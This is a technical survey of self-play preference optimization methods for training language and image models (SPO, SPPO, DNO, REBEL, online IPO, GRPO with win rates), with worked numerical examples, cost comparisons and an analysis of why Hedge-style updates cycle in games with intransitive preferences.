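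### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A shared queue works only if every trajectory attempts the same task. A rater can't usefully compare an answer about cooking with one about tax law. When there are prompts, SPO samples $k$ responses to each one and compares them with each other:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} M(y_i, y_j \mid x).$$

The other responses are independent samples from the current policy, so this reward is correct on average for any $k \ge 2$. Computing it takes $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons per prompt.

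The rewards within each group add up to zero, since one response's gain is another's loss. This affects how SPO works with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for language models that subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this subtraction can change what the policy learns when rewards depend on the other responses in the group. For example, if two responses each earn a bonus for differing from the other, the subtraction cancels the bonus.

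Subtracting the average is harmless when win rates are the only reward, because the average is the same for every group. But when training adds another reward, such as a length penalty, the subtraction changes how much weight the win rate gets relative to it. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, that weight is multiplied by $k/(k-1)$, which doubles it with two samples and raises it by 14% with eight.

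Some versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two samples, margins of +0.02 and −0.02 become +1 and −1, as would margins of +0.9 and −0.9. If the judge reports a probability, the policy learns only which response is preferred, not by how much. In a three-way cycle, this moves the minimax winner to an even split. If the judge gives only a verdict, normalisation preserves the strength of the preference, because a response that wins 51% of the time receives +1 in 51% of comparisons.

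Gao and colleagues also prove that GRPO's update on such rewards is generally not the gradient of any objective. No single quantity rises throughout training, which makes sense for a game with cycles, where each improvement can leave the policy vulnerable to a different response.

Win rates may help even when preferences contain no cycles. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses win rates within a group to train image generators. One of its experiments converts an ordinary reward model's scores into win rates by comparing every pair of images in the group. Training on the raw scores made the images drift towards a dark style, and training on the win rates greatly reduced this. Both runs used the same reward model, and its preferences had no cycles, so the benefit must come from the form of the reward. A likely reason is that an image that exploits a flaw in the reward model may get an extreme score, but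 its win rate cannot exceed 100%.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained with GRPO on verdicts between its responses and an anchor response. For $k$ responses to a prompt, this takes $k$ comparisons, rather than the $k(k-1)/2$ needed to compare all pairs. The response and the anchor appear in the same order in every comparison for a prompt, so a judge's bias towards one position cancels within the group. The verdicts worked better than separate scores, which used only about a quarter of the available range within each group. Training against an anchor is not self-play, however. If the anchor stays the same, each response's win rate against it is a fixed score, and the reward stops distinguishing between responses once the policy always beats the anchor.

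### Tests against a reward model

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a baseline that kept updating its reward model during training. The reward model learned from comparisons between the policy's own trajectories, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and scored each step from the current state and action. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy network. This baseline is stronger than the usual two-stage pipeline. Its results consistently got worse when the researchers froze the reward model partway through training.

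The first test used the three-option cycle of X, Y and Z with several sets of group sizes, so the researchers could calculate the minimax winner exactly. They trained each policy with PPO for 50 million steps and recorded how often it chose each option over the whole run. SPO's average choices almost exactly matched the minimax winner for every set of group sizes. Policies trained with a reward model typically settled on one option.

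The reward model was hard to tune. With infrequent updates, or with a weaker incentive to keep choosing at random, the policy settled early on an arbitrary option. More frequent updates, which in theory might have led to the minimax winner, made training unstable. The comparison is therefore evidence that SPO reaches a mixture more easily, but it doesn't show that a reward model can't reach one.

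This test confirms the theorem under favourable conditions. A formula supplied the preferences, and comparing each choice with the full queue of 1,000 would take 50 billion comparisons, even though the problem has only three options. The result also concerns average behaviour. The same is true of a test with cyclic preferences on a simulated four-legged robot, which cycled through the options during training.

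**Preferences that follow a reward.** In the next test, on simulated control tasks, the program always chose the trajectory with the higher total reward. This should have favoured the reward model, because there was a correct reward function for it to learn. SPO still matched or outperformed the reward model, measured by performance after a given number of simulated steps over 10 runs.

The earlier totals of about a million comparisons for SPO and 2.5 million for the reward model come from this test. SPO's total counts 100 comparisons per episode (the queue length), which implies about 10,000 episodes. The reward model's total counts 64 pairs per update, which implies about 39,000 updates.

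SPO's reward in this test helps to explain the result. When the better trajectory always wins, a trajectory's win rate over 100 comparisons is its rank among the last 100, so the policy gets accurate information about how each episode compares with recent ones. The reward model has to be trained to score every step from the same kind of comparison, and its errors affect the policy. Learning a reward offers little when the judge is always right and can be queried freely.

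The reward model's advantage with noisy labels, mentioned earlier, comes from a test in which the program reversed its answer with a fixed probability $\epsilon$. The reward model did better than SPO on only some tasks, and on the others the two performed about equally well.

Such errors multiply every margin by $1 - 2\epsilon$, so the minimax winners stay the same as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half. But the errors make win rates harder to estimate. If a trajectory is better than 70% of the queue and the judge is wrong 20% of the time, its expected win rate falls to 62%. Its lead over a trajectory that is better than half the queue shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. The label errors also add a standard error of 4 points with a queue of 100, and 13 points with a queue of 10. Swamy and colleagues used the queue of 100 in this test because of the noise.

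Swamy and colleagues suggest that a preference model updated during training might average out these errors, as a reward model does, but they leave this question for later work. The noisy test is probably more relevant to practice than the one with perfect labels, because people's judgements are inconsistent.

### People, language models and fixed datasets

Short programs, not people, gave all the preferences in these experiments. They did so instantly, and any errors were random and independent. Human errors may be systematic, and averaging over more comparisons doesn't remove a shared bias.

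Swamy and colleagues also did not train a language model or run the version of SPO that compares several responses to a prompt. In their tests, every trajectory attempted the same task, so they could compare each new one with a hundred earlier ones without extra sampling. A language model has to generate new responses to compare for every prompt.

Swamy and colleagues also did not test SPO on a fixed dataset of human comparisons. For that case, they propose fitting a preference model to the data and running SPO with the model as judge. If, for example, the model's predicted win probabilities are within 3 percentage points of the truth for every pair, a policy that ties or beats every rival according to the model will actually win at least 47% of the time against each of them. But a fixed dataset cannot ensure such accuracy for every pair, and they leave open how to handle this uncertainty.

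## Self-play updates for language models

Swamy and colleagues did not test SPO on language models, where each prompt is a separate game whose options are all the responses a model could write. In the spring of 2024, four groups published self-play methods that can run at this scale. All four methods turn reinforcement learning into regression by fitting the policy's log-probabilities to targets computed from comparisons. They differ mainly in how they handle a quantity that nobody can compute.

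### The ideal update

The starting point is Hedge, with a response's win rate against the current policy as its payoff. Write $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ for the average of $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ over responses $y'$ from $\pi_t$. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big).$$

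Suppose a policy has sampled four responses to a prompt, and a preference model gives these probabilities that the response in the row beats the one in the column:

| | A | B | C | D | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.575 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| **D** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The win rate is the average of the row, including the response's tie with itself. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the preferences contain a cycle. D loses to all three. If these were the only possible responses and each had a probability of 25%, the update with $\eta = 2$ would change their probabilities to 30.9%, 27.9%, 26.6% and 14.6%. A gains the most, even though it loses to C.

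A real model has far more possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the normalising constant $Z_t(x)$ is a sum over all of them. The win rate is also an average over all possible opponents, so it has to be estimated from a few samples. Even if both quantities were known, training could not set the probability of each response separately, because all the probabilities depend on the same network weights.

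Sampling can give a decent estimate of $Z_t(x)$ when $\eta$ is small. At $\eta = 2$, every term in the average lies between 1 and 7.4. At $\eta = 1000$, a few rare responses with very high win rates could dominate the average, and a small sample would probably miss them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the constant, since the ideal update is also the policy that maximises

$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

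PPO can optimise this objective, as it does in SPO for some tasks. But Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) note in *REBEL* that fine-tuning a language model with PPO means keeping four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the judge and a critic that predicts rewards. PPO also needs new samples as the policy changes. The regression methods drop the critic, and most can train on a large batch of responses generated in advance.

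### SPPO sets a target for each response

Taking logarithms of the ideal update gives an equation for the log-ratio between the new policy and the current one:

$$h(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x).$$

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* fits the left side to the right with a squared loss. To avoid estimating the normaliser, SPPO replaces $\log Z_t(x)$ with the constant $\eta/2$:

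$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_t}\Big[\Big(h(y) - \eta\big(P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

A response that wins half the time has a target of zero and should keep its current probability. Better responses should become more likely and worse ones less likely. In the example, with $\eta = 2$:

| Response | Win rate minus ½ | SPPO target for $h$ | Exact value of $h$ |
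|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| **B** | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| **C** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| **D** | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.54 |

The SPPO targets are all too high by 0.04. If the policy met them, the four probabilities would add up to 103.9%. The constant $\eta/2$ can never exceed $\log Z_t(x)$, because the average win rate under $\pi_t$ is exactly one half and the exponential is convex. The two are equal only when every response wins half the time.

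Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that each pair has a clear winner, which is equally likely to be either response. With many opponents, every win rate then approaches one half and $Z_t(x)$ approaches $e^{\eta/2}$. But if all win rates are equal, there is nothing to learn. More convincingly, they also show that the squared loss is closely related to a policy gradient, the standard way to adjust a policy towards higher rewards. Subtracting any constant from the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the average policy gradient update.

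The guarantee applies to the version with the true normaliser. If the policy can solve the regression exactly in every round and $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average of the policies over $T$ rounds has a duality gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the usual rate for Hedge.

The experiments are far from these conditions. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with $\eta = 1000$. Hedge's standard bound on average regret includes a term of $\eta/8$, which is 125 here. Average regret can never exceed 1, so the bound does not constrain these runs. The policy also often cannot reach its targets. Response A's target would be a log-probability increase of 125, but if its current probability were $e^{-100}$, the largest possible increase would be 100. Each round made one pass over about 20,000 prompts, and this amount of training probably limited how far the policy moved more than the targets did.

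The experiments also used five responses per prompt to estimate win rates, and trained only on the best and worst. In the example, these would be A (target 0.25) and D (target −0.50). The judge, PairRM, outputs a strength difference $s(y,y')$, which the logistic function converts into a probability. PairRM can represent cycles because it computes this difference directly for each pair.

### DNO fits differences, so the normaliser cancels

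The normaliser is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when one response's equation is subtracted from another's:

$$h(y_1) - h(y_2) = \eta\,\big[P(y_1 \succ \pi_t \mid x) - P(y_2 \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big].$$

This is the step that removes the normaliser in DPO. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, apply it to win rates. Write $d$ for the difference between the two win rates. DNO converts $d$ into a soft label $\sigma(d)$ and fits it with a cross-entropy loss:

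$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DNO}} = -\,\sigma(d)\,\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{h(y_1)-h(y_2)}{\eta}\Big) - \sigma(-d)\,\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{h(y_2)-h(y_1)}{\eta}\Big).$$

For a given pair, the loss is lowest when the gap in log-ratios is exactly $\eta d$. (In the paper, $\eta$ stands for the inverse of the step size used here.) The four responses give six pairs:

| Pair | Difference in win rate | DNO soft label | Target gap in $h$ |
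|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 0.375 | 0.593 | 0.75 |
| B over D | 0.325 | 0.581 | 0.65 |
| C over D | 0.30 | 0.574 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 0.075 | 0.519 | 0.15 |
| A over B | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.10 |
| B over C | 0.025 | 0.506 | 0.05 |

Each gap is the difference between two responses' exact values of $h$. It is also the difference between their SPPO targets, since the error in SPPO's constant is the same for every response. The label for A over C is above one half, although C beats A in a direct comparison, because a single update can only give each response a score and A has a higher win rate against the policy as a whole. The cycle affects later rounds, when the policy and the win rates have changed.

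**The practical version.** The method in the experiments is simpler. For each prompt, Rosset and colleagues sample $K$ responses from the current policy, add an answer from GPT-4 and rank them all. They keep pairs that are far apart in the ranking and train on them with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\tilde\beta\,[h(y^+) - h(y^-)]\big).$$

Here $y^+$ is the better response of the pair, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\tilde\beta$ sets the scale. This loss replaces the soft label with 1. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the label cannot exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and in the example the largest is 0.593. Rosset and colleagues note that multiplying the win rates by a constant $c$ and rescaling the log-ratios to match does not change the ideal update. For the label to reach 0.95, $c$ would have to be about 8 for A over D and about 39 for A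 over C. With a larger constant, the method needs more data for the same accuracy, which is why they keep only the pairs with large margins.

The filter removes close comparisons, such as A against C, so the policy learns nothing from them directly. The original DNO loss rises if A's lead over D grows past 0.75, but the DPO loss has no target gap and keeps falling as the lead grows. Wu and colleagues describe the practical algorithm as essentially iterated DPO. The GPT-4 answers also let the policy learn from a stronger model's writing, so the algorithm is not pure self-play.

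**The guarantees.** For the original loss, Rosset and colleagues bound the distance between the policy that training produces and the ideal update. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. If the class of policies contains the ideal update and the log-ratios are bounded, the average squared distance after training on $N$ pairs is at most of order

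$$\frac{C_t\,\log|\Pi|}{N},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many pairs. The coefficient $C_t$ is large when the training pairs come from a very different distribution than the ideal update and the policy that training produces. Rosset and colleagues do not expect fine-tuning to change the model's behaviour much, so responses from the current policy should be close enough to both. This is one reason the method samples new responses in every round. They expect the errors from successive rounds to add to the error in Swamy and colleagues' bound for the average policy.

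They also show that every ideal update is an improvement. The new policy maximises $P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$, and keeping the old policy would score one half, so

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

In the example, the new policy beats the old one 53.6% of the time, and the bound is 51.7%. Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement and count it as an advantage of DNO, but it holds for any method that carries out the ideal update accurately, including SPPO. It also compares each policy only with the previous one. In the earlier game with answers X, Y and Z, a policy could switch from always answering Y to always answering X, then Z, then Y again, and beat its predecessor every time.

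### REBEL and online IPO need fewer comparisons

SPPO and DNO estimate win rates before training on them. The other two methods use noisier targets and leave the averaging to the regression.

REBEL began as a method for ordinary rewards. It samples two responses and fits the gap in their log-ratios to the difference in their rewards. For general preferences, Gao and colleagues draw a third response $y''$ from the current policy and ask how each of the other two does against it:

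$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REBEL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[h(y) - h(y')\big] - \big[P(y \succ y'' \mid x) - P(y' \succ y'' \mid x)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

They use margins instead of probabilities, which only doubles the step size. In the example, if the third response is another copy of A, A's probability of beating it minus C's is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$. The difference is 0.3 against B, −0.1 against C and 0.2 against D. The average of the four is 0.075, which is the difference between A's and C's win rates in the DNO table. A squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, so one opponent per example is enough if there are many examples. The judge can also just name a winner instead of giving each probability.

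The first response $y$ has to come from the current policy, but $y'$ can come from a fixed dataset. For ordinary rewards, Gao and colleagues prove that one of the policies from $T$ rounds has an average reward within order

$$\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\,\epsilon}$$

of any comparison policy's. Here $\epsilon$ is the regression's average squared error on responses like those in training, and $C$ is the largest ratio between the probability that the comparison policy gives a response and the probability that the source of $y'$ gives it. SPPO's guarantee requires an exact solution, whereas this one allows errors. They extend the analysis to general preferences as well.

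The bound's weakness is $C$, which can be huge for long texts. If the comparison policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. The bound would then be useful only if the regression error were tiny. Gao and colleagues suspect that some condition of this kind is unavoidable for general preferences.

REBEL's language-model experiments all used reward models, and they leave open whether a preference model would do better. The results show that the size of a reward difference is useful. In one test, models learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. REBEL was tested against iterated DPO, which learned only which of two summaries had the higher reward. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, REBEL won 55.1% of comparisons with the human summaries and iterated DPO won 47.2%. With a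 2.8-billion-parameter model, they won 70.2% and 63.1%. In another test, both methods trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same best and worst of five responses. After one round, REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO.

**Online IPO** needs only two responses and one verdict. IPO was designed for a fixed dataset, with a policy that maximises its win rate against the data minus a KL penalty. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, keep the loss but sample both responses from the current policy:

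$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],$$

where $y^+$ is whichever response the judge picks. Gradients flow through the log-ratios but not through the sampling. The reference policy stays fixed, while the other three methods measure changes from the current policy.

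The target gap is the same size whether the winner is much better or only slightly better, but the strength of the preference still affects the average target because the worse response sometimes wins. If $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $p$, the target for the gap between them is $+1/(2\beta)$ with probability $p$ and $-1/(2\beta)$ otherwise, which averages to $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$.

With $\beta = 0.5$ and a uniform reference, direct comparisons between A and C push A's log-ratio minus C's towards −0.2, because C usually wins. But the policy has to fit all the pairs at once. When the current policy is also uniform, the best fit gives each response a log-ratio of $(P(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac12)/\beta$, up to a constant, so online IPO learns from win rates without computing them. A's log-ratio is then 0.15 higher than C's, the same gap as in the DNO table.

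The policy and its data change together, so training can only settle at a policy that satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi \mid x)/\beta\big).$$

Calandriello and colleagues show that such a policy is the Nash equilibrium of the regularised preference game, in which each player has a KL penalty. They also prove that the expected gradient of the loss points in the same direction as the self-play gradient in that game. These results identify a policy at which training can stop, but they do not guarantee that training reaches it. They also introduce IPO-MD, which, like Nash-MD, samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies.

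Using the DPO loss instead of the IPO loss in the same procedure leads to a different policy. Suppose there are two responses, the first wins 70% of the time, $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is uniform. Online IPO settles at a log-ratio gap of $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$, so it gives the first response 55% of the time. Online DPO settles at the gap implied by the Bradley-Terry model, $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, so it gives the first response 70% of the time. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the equilibrium is a stopping point of online DPO only when the preference is evenly split.

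### Where the losses differ

When a round begins, the policy has not yet moved, and most of these losses push it in the same direction. Wu and colleagues compare the losses for a single pair with a clear winner. Let $a$ be the winner's log-ratio divided by the step size and $b$ the loser's. Apart from constants, the losses are:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, practical DNO | $-\log\sigma(a-b)$ | never |
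| IPO | $(a-b-1)^2$ | $a-b = 1$ |
| SPPO | $(a-\tfrac12)^2 + (b+\tfrac12)^2$ | $a = \tfrac12$ and $b = -\tfrac12$ |

At $a = b = 0$, the gradients of all three losses raise the winner's log-probability and lower the loser's by equal amounts, so their first updates differ only in step size. The same is true of REBEL's first update when one of its two responses does better against the third. The updates diverge as training continues on the same batch, so the choice of loss matters more for methods that make a full pass over thousands of prompts than for those that sample again after each step.

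Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO's separate targets are an advantage, because a loss on the gap between two responses can fall while both become less likely. To open a gap of 0.75 between A and D, a policy could raise A by 0.25 and lower D by 0.5. It could also lower A by 1 and D by 1.75, which would shift probability to responses that nobody has judged. Wu and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO lowers the loser's likelihood but barely changes the winner's.

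Gao and colleagues object that SPPO gets its separate targets from a heuristic constant, whereas comparing paired responses cancels the normaliser exactly. In principle, correct gaps between all possible responses are enough to determine each response's probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. But training covers only a tiny share of the possible responses, so nothing enforces the right probabilities for the rest. An approximate target for the winner's probability may therefore be better than none, even if the constant is slightly wrong.

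### Samples and comparisons per prompt

The cost of a method depends on whether it is more expensive to generate responses or to judge them. Counting each pair once, the methods need:

| Method | Responses | Comparisons | Responses in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, as tested | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Practical DNO, with pairwise ranking | $K$, plus one from GPT-4 | $K(K+1)/2$ | 2 for each pair kept |
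| REBEL, with preferences | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Online IPO | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Asking the judge about each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons. Estimating SPPO's normaliser instead of using the constant would take $B$ more responses per prompt and about $KB$ more comparisons. With $K = B = 5$, that adds 25 comparisons to the original 10.

SPPO makes two comparisons for each response it generates, while online IPO makes one for every two responses. SPPO's approach makes sense when the judge takes little compute to run, as PairRM does with only 0.4 billion parameters. Over three rounds and about 60,000 prompts, SPPO needs about 600,000 comparisons. Online IPO would need 60,000 for one pass over the same prompts, though its signal from each prompt would be much noisier.

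DNO can avoid a quadratic number of comparisons by scoring each response separately, which takes only $K+1$ ratings per prompt. Wu and colleagues point out that DNO's experiments did this, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, separate scores cannot represent cycles in the judge's preferences.

Five responses give only a rough estimate of each one's win rate. Each response has four opponents, so if the judge picks a winner instead of giving a probability, the standard error can be as large as 25 percentage points. Picking the best and worst of the five adds bias, because the response with the highest estimated win rate probably also faced weaker opponents by chance. Its target will tend to be too high, and the worst response's target will tend to be too low.

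### Win rates as a reward for GRPO

The first gradient step of SPPO changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its win rate minus one half. GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the group average, makes almost the same update when the rewards are win rates. In the example, the average win rate is 0.5, so subtracting it gives the same centred win rates as SPPO. GRPO then usually divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.147. The results, called advantages, are 0.85 for A, 0.51 for B, 0.34 for C and −1.70 for D.

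In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt a similar influence, whereas in SPPO a prompt whose responses are about equally good has targets near zero and changes the policy very little. GRPO also has no target log-ratio. It limits how much the policy changes by clipping large updates, often with a KL penalty. It samples new responses much more often than once per pass over the data.

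*Pref-GRPO*, the method for training image generators, uses win rates in this way. The paper attributes the failures of score-based training to "illusory advantage". Reward models often give similar images almost identical scores, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. Win rates are spread more widely, so the paper argues that they should give a more reliable signal.

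This explanation is incomplete, because win rates can also exaggerate trivial differences. Pref-GRPO's judge picks a winner from each pair of images. If its choices among eight images contain no cycle, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however similar the images are, and the best image gets an advantage of 1.53. Win rates do prevent any one image from getting an extreme advantage. With raw scores, a single outlier in a group of eight can get an advantage of up to 2.65. This fits the earlier suggestion that win rates help by limiting the reward for exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

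The measured gains come mostly from changing the judge. Training on a reward model's scores gave 63.6% on UniGenBench, which tests how well images match their prompts. Converting the same scores into win rates raised this to 64.3%, and using a different model that compares images directly raised it to 69.5%. On GenEval, a similar test, the three results were 67.3%, 68.1% and 70.5%. Converting scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but it accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.9 of the 3.3 gained on GenEval.

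When the researchers reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, the method's UniGenBench score fell by 1.5 points, to 67.9%, which is still above the result from raw scores. These reversals shrink the differences between expected win rates by a fifth, but dividing by the standard deviation largely restores their scale, so the main effect is extra noise.

The comparisons cost less time than their number suggests, because the judge can process them in parallel:

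| Images per prompt | Judge requests per step, scores | Judge requests per step, win rates | Time, scores | Time, win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 112 | 3 s | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 480 | 5 s | 22 s |

These times cover only the judging, on four dedicated processors. With language models, comparisons also take longer when the responses are longer. The judge does not need to compare every pair in a larger group. Comparing each of 16 responses with three others chosen at random takes 24 comparisons instead of 120, and the win rates are still correct on average, though noisier.

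## Whether self-play removes the instability of adversarial training

Swamy and colleagues give two reasons for training one policy instead of two: two large models use twice the memory, and adversarial training is notoriously unstable. Self-play clearly saves the memory, but whether it is also more stable depends on where the instability comes from.

### Why two learners spiral

Suppose two players each pick a number. One picks $x$ and tries to make $f(x,y) = xy$ small, and the other picks $y$ and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new position is

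$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x.$$

The cross terms cancel in the squared distance from equilibrium:

$$(x')^2 + (y')^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, it grows by about 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as when they started. Each step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so the players circle it and drift outwards. A smaller step slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

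The average position ends up much closer to the origin than the final position does. Each step changes $x$ by $-\eta y$, so the average of $y$ over $T$ steps is $(x_0 - x_T)/(\eta T)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, players who start at a distance of 1 from the origin are at a distance of 1.65 after 10,000 steps, but the average of $y$ is within 0.03 of zero.

### One learner spirals too

The proof of SPO's main theorem treats the single learner as two identical players who start from the same policy and make the same updates. The single learner therefore cycles whenever two such players would.

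Rock-paper-scissors shows this happening. Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, scissors 30% and paper 20%. Against this policy, rock earns $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$, scissors earns $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, and paper earns $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. With $\eta = 1$, Hedge multiplies the three probabilities by $e^{0.1}$, $e^{-0.3}$ and $e^{0.2}$. The results add up to 1.019, and dividing by this total gives 0.542, 0.218 and 0.240. The minimax winner plays each option a third of the time, so rock was already too common and has become more so. Further updates give:

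| Updates | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 0.542 | 0.218 | 0.240 | 0.0283 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.158 | 0.324 | 0.0265 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.123 | 0.582 | 0.0212 |
| 6 | 0.104 | 0.246 | 0.650 | 0.0166 |

Paper overtakes rock, and scissors then starts to recover. At the start, the best rival could win 60% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. After six updates, a rival that always plays scissors wins 77%.

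The last column measures how close the policy is to the minimax winner, since the product is largest, at 1/27 or 0.037, when the three probabilities are equal. It can never rise. The three payoffs always add up to zero, because each option beats one other and loses to one. The exponentials therefore cancel in the product, and one update simply divides it by $Z^3$, where

$$Z = \sum_i p_i e^{\eta u_i} \;\ge\; \exp\Big(\eta \sum_i p_i u_i\Big) = e^0 = 1.$$

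The inequality is Jensen's, which says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average payoff is zero because a policy ties with itself. If the policy gives every option some probability, $Z$ equals 1 only at the even mixture, so from any other starting point the policy moves further from the even mixture in every round.

For any preference game with a minimax winner $p^*$, the same calculation gives

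$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_t) - \eta\, M(p^*, p_t) + \log Z_t.$$

The term $\log Z_t$ is never negative and moves the policy away from the minimax winner $p^*$, while the margin $M(p^*, p_t)$ moves it back when positive. If one response beats all the others, the margin is positive and can outweigh $\log Z_t$. But if the minimax winner gives every response positive probability, every response ties with it and the margin is always zero. Hedge therefore has trouble in the games that motivate using a minimax winner instead of a score, where preferences form a cycle and the solution is a lottery over responses.

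The average policy still converges. An option's probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much total payoff it can accumulate. Since $\log Z_t$ is at most $\eta^2/2$ when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, any option's margin against the average policy after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\log(1/p_1)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{2},$$

where $p_1$ is the option's starting probability. With the starting policy above, $\eta = 0.01$ and 100,000 rounds, no rival beats the average by a margin of more than 0.007. The final policy is further from the even mixture than the first one was.

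### What self-play does remove

Self-play does remove one source of instability, any mismatch between the players. Suppose two separate Hedge learners play rock-paper-scissors, both close to the even mixture. Their positions can be split into a midpoint and a difference. To a first approximation, each spirals outwards independently, growing by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2/3}$ per round. With $\eta = 1$, a small difference between the players grows by about 15% per round and is more than five times as large after 12 rounds, or one full turn. Self-play keeps the difference at zero, but the midpoint still spirals outwards.

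When two neural networks train against each other, different random samples or learning rates can leave them mismatched. Mismatches are a bigger problem when the networks have different jobs, as in generative adversarial networks, where a generator produces images and a detector tries to identify fakes. If the detector becomes too good, the generator may get little useful information from it. A policy that plays itself avoids this mismatch because its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is.

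It is unclear whether training one policy instead of two improves stability in practice, because Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model but not with two dueling policies.

### Circling in trained policies

One of their experiments does show the circling. The agent was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface, and the preferences depended on where it finished. A trajectory lost to any other whose endpoint was up to 45 degrees further around the starting point. Moving ahead by less than 45 degrees was therefore always an improvement, but enough of these moves lead back to the original direction. The preferences also favoured endpoints further from the starting point, up to a distance of 10, because the robot can easily change its angle when it is close to that point. Distance had a weight of 0.3 and angle 0.7.

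By symmetry, the minimax winner should finish in every direction equally often, at a distance of at least 10. Swamy and colleagues plotted the robot's final position every 100,000 steps. In all ten runs, the positions traced full circles with a radius of about 10. The researchers present this as a success because the average behaviour matches the minimax winner. But the final position moved steadily around the circle during training, as Hedge cycles in rock-paper-scissors, so the policy at any one time favoured some directions over others.

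This matters because SPO's practical version returns the policy that performs best on validation data instead of the average. In the Ant experiment, that policy would finish at one point on the circle, and another policy that finished slightly further round would beat it on angle.

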